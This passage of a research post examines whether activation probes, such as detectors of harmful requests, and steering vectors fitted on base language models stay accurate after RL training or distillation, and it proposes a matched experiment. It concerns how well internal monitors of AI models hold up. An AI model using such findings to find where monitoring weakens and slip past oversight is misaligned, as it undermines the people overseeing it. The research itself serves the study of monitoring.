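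However, more change to a model doesn't necessarily make a probe less accurate. The general samples partly resemble chat training, which seems to make harmful requests slightly easier to detect. In Tsatsos's experiment, probes fitted on chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher in AUC than probes fitted and tested on their base models. For the distilled models, the gain was 0.003 to 0.026. If the general samples caused some of that gain, DeepSeek's distilled models would look better than models distilled only on mathematics. The published breakdown doesn't include the number of samples about harmful requests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

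For the general samples, DeepSeek also asked for reasoning that used a conversational tone and short paragraphs, and that began by working out who the user was and what they needed. A model trained on such text might represent the purpose of a request more clearly by the end of the prompt, which would help a probe for harmful requests but not necessarily one for truth. A different teacher could give a different result even with the same questions.

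### The choice of base

A reasoning model's name does not reliably identify its base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained from the general Qwen2.5-7B. If a researcher fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to both, distillation would look worse than it should, because the distilled model has also had extra mathematical pretraining. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so a probe fitted on the pretrained Llama model would have to survive chat training as well as distillation.

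Bases also differ in how much reasoning text they saw in pretraining. Zeng and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 bases, whose pretraining used a lot of synthetic data, already follow instructions and reflect on their work. They had GPT-4o count reasoning behaviours in answers to olympiad problems as RL progressed:

- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B checked their work and backtracked from the start, and RL changed this very little.
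- In Llama-3.1-8B, verification and listing of cases became about three to four times as common.
- In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from almost none to about half of the answers.

RL changes a base model less if the model already reasons the way RL would train it to, as Qwen2.5 does, so a comparison based only on Qwen2.5 could underestimate how much RL changes other models. A teacher's traces should also be more probable under such a base model, which would make distillation appear to preserve concept directions better too. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

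Prior exposure to reasoning text can't be the only reason that these models seemed unchanged internally. The SimpleRL-Zoo version of Llama-3.1-8B had clearly changed its behaviour, but in Tsatsos's preliminary run its activations on short prompts were as close to its base model's as the Qwen models' were to theirs. Either a very small internal change was enough to alter the behaviour, or the larger changes occur later, while the model is writing its solution.

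In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to rule out prior exposure to reasoning models' output. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024 before the first OpenAI reasoning model, for about 10,000 RL updates. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the chat version. RL can therefore produce a useful gain without that exposure, although they did not measure the model's activations. A base model like this would be a good starting point for testing probes.

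### Prompt format and short prompts

Tsatsos's bare prompts differ from those reasoning models usually receive. During Open-Reasoner-Zero's training, every problem appeared in the same template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and includes an instruction for the assistant to think before answering. Zeng and colleagues used simpler prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and several small models because complicated ones made training unstable.

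Without its usual introduction, an RL-trained model may behave more like its base. The same could happen to a distilled model, but it probably learned to reason in more situations from DeepSeek's varied samples than the RL-trained models did from a few thousand mathematics problems. Bare prompts would then hide more of the effect of training in the RL-trained models than in the distilled ones.

The length of the text probably has a similar effect. Tsatsos's activations came from the last eight tokens of a short prompt, whereas DeepSeek's mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens. At the end of the prompt, a distilled model is about to write an opening in its teacher's style, so it should already differ somewhat from its base. An RL-trained model may begin much as its base would and differ only later, when it starts to check its work.

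Testing on long traces also requires choosing whose traces to use. DeepSeek-R1's traces resemble the training data of a distilled model but not that of an RL-trained one. If each model is instead tested on its own solutions, the comparison mixes changes in the model with changes in the text. It is probably best to run all the models on both kinds of trace and report the results separately.

### One base with both kinds of descendant

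Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the RL-trained Oat-Zero-7B with the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They concluded that distillation lets a model solve problems its base cannot, while RL only makes it more reliable on problems the base could already solve.

Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

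$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL-trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families. RL-trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The distilled model, however, solved considerably more problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts. To check whether the base models were just guessing, they read the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems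 that the models sometimes solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23.

They also found that Qwen2.5-7B assigned fairly high probability to answers from its RL-trained SimpleRL-Zoo version, about as high as to the more typical of its own answers. This supports the previous section's explanation of drift, that RL mostly reinforces text the base model would write anyway, but the test covered only two problems.

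Zeng and colleagues had already reported contrary evidence from Mistral-Small-24B, where RL raised pass@k on two competition benchmarks by 13 to 30 points and the advantage remained at 128 attempts. They argue that RL does more than make existing answers more likely. The two results may be compatible, because the Mistral base's answers hardly ever included self-checks before RL, unlike those of the Qwen2.5 bases used in most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The Mistral base might also match the RL-trained model if given more than 128 attempts. Still, the claim that RL cannot widen the range of problems a model solves seems too strong for base models in general.

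The claim about distillation has a different weakness, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wider range could come from imitation, the teacher's knowledge or the amount of data. The model learned from hundreds of thousands of solutions by a far larger model, on code and science as well as mathematics. Yue and colleagues did not fine-tune the base model on its own correct answers, which would have shown how much imitation achieves without a teacher.

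Like the gap recovered, pass@k doesn't directly show whether a concept direction survives. Tsatsos's probe kept its AUC on this same distilled model.

### Models trained by both methods

DeepSeek-R1 shows why a model with both kinds of training can't represent either kind alone. According to the supplement, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base in both SFT stages. Taken literally, this means that the second SFT stage did not start from the weights that the first RL stage had produced. If so, that RL stage influenced the final model only through the solutions its model generated for the second SFT stage. The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL.

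On that reading, most of the change from DeepSeek-V3-Base to DeepSeek-R1 could come from SFT, even though DeepSeek-R1 is usually presented as a success for RL. The SFT was also unusual because an earlier model trained from the same base had written the reasoning samples. The distilled Qwen and Llama models learned from the same samples, which came from a model unrelated to them.

DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues also tested, is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with further RL on code. If a probe from Qwen2.5-14B failed on it, either distillation or RL could be responsible. Testing the probe on the distilled model too would show how much RL added to the failure, but RL that starts from a base model may have a different effect. Zeng and colleagues found that SFT on conventional solutions before RL limited the model's later exploration and lowered its final performance.

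### A proposed matched test

None of the studies described so far separates all these factors. The following design is a proposal for an experiment that would. It extends Huan and colleagues' matched runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, which already cover distillation and RL. A full test would train four versions of the base:

| Version | Who writes the training text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
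| Distillation | The teacher | Every token of the teacher's correct solutions |
| SFT on own answers | The base, before training | Every token of its own correct solutions |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself, during training | The teacher's probabilities for each token the model writes |
| RL | The model itself, during training | Whether the final answer is correct |

All four would use the same questions, restricted to those that both the base and the teacher answer correctly at least some of the time. Otherwise the model trained on its own answers would see only the easier questions. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

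1. Before training, fit probes on the base for several concepts, such as harmful requests, truth and some property of the text that has nothing to do with reasoning. Fix the layers, scaling and thresholds. For at least one concept, also find a vector that already steers the base.
2. Train each version with at least three random seeds and save checkpoints often.
3. Compare checkpoints with equal accuracy on a difficult mathematics benchmark. Then compare checkpoints with equal activation drift, using the distance that each text's full activation has moved, averaged over texts.
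4. At each checkpoint, measure the AUC of the transferred probe and the own probe, the false alarms at the old threshold, and the rotation of the concept directions and of control directions built from unrelated labels.
5. Steer the base and the trained models over a range of strengths, scaled to the size of each model's activations. Use both the old vector and one fitted to the trained model.
6. Repeat the measurements on bare prompts, on prompts in the training format, and at several points in long solutions by the teacher and by the base.

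The second comparison in step 3 may require stopping distillation very early, because an RL-trained model might never drift as far as a fully distilled one. The prompt set should also be larger than XSTest. Tsatsos's 95% intervals for a change in AUC were as wide as ±0.042 on XSTest, but about ±0.015 or narrower on the independent set, which had nearly 2,000 toxic and harmful-sounding prompts. A set of that size should be enough to detect a difference of 0.03 between two training methods, if that difference is larger than the variation between seeds.

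| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Old probes work better after RL at equal accuracy, but not at equal drift | RL preserves probes because it moves activations less |
| Old probes work better after RL at equal drift too | RL moves activations in ways that interfere less with the probes |
| SFT on own answers preserves probes as well as RL does | The source of the text matters more than the use of rewards |
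| On-policy distillation preserves probes as well as RL does | Learning from a teacher is safe for probes if the model writes the text |
| On-policy distillation does as much damage as ordinary distillation | Moving towards the teacher's choices causes the damage, whoever writes the text |
| All four versions do equally well at equal accuracy | The differences between public models come from their recipes |

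Comparing the old probes and vectors with newly fitted ones would show whether a drop in their performance comes from an outdated direction or from a concept that has become harder to read or steer.

A result on one base model would not settle the general question, so the test should be repeated on a base model from another family. Llama-3.1-8B could be used, but Zeng and colleagues' recipe raised its MATH500 accuracy only to 23.0%, so the comparison at equal accuracy might have to use a fairly weak distilled model.

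### What existing models allow

Part of this test needs no new training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an RL-trained descendant, Oat-Zero-7B, and a distilled one that Tsatsos has already tested. Qwen2.5-32B also has an RL-trained descendant, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and a distilled one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Applying each base model's probes and steering vectors to both of its descendants would control for the base model, but not for the data or amount of training.

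With open releases such as OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a checkpoint for each training stage, a researcher could fit a probe on the base model and apply it after SFT, after preference training and after RL to see where any loss occurs. But RL in this sequence starts from a model that SFT has already changed, and each stage uses different data, so an RL run directly from the same base is also needed. Applying the Olmo-3-7B probes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* to an SFT checkpoint of the same model would also remove the mismatch between that paper's SFT and RL models.
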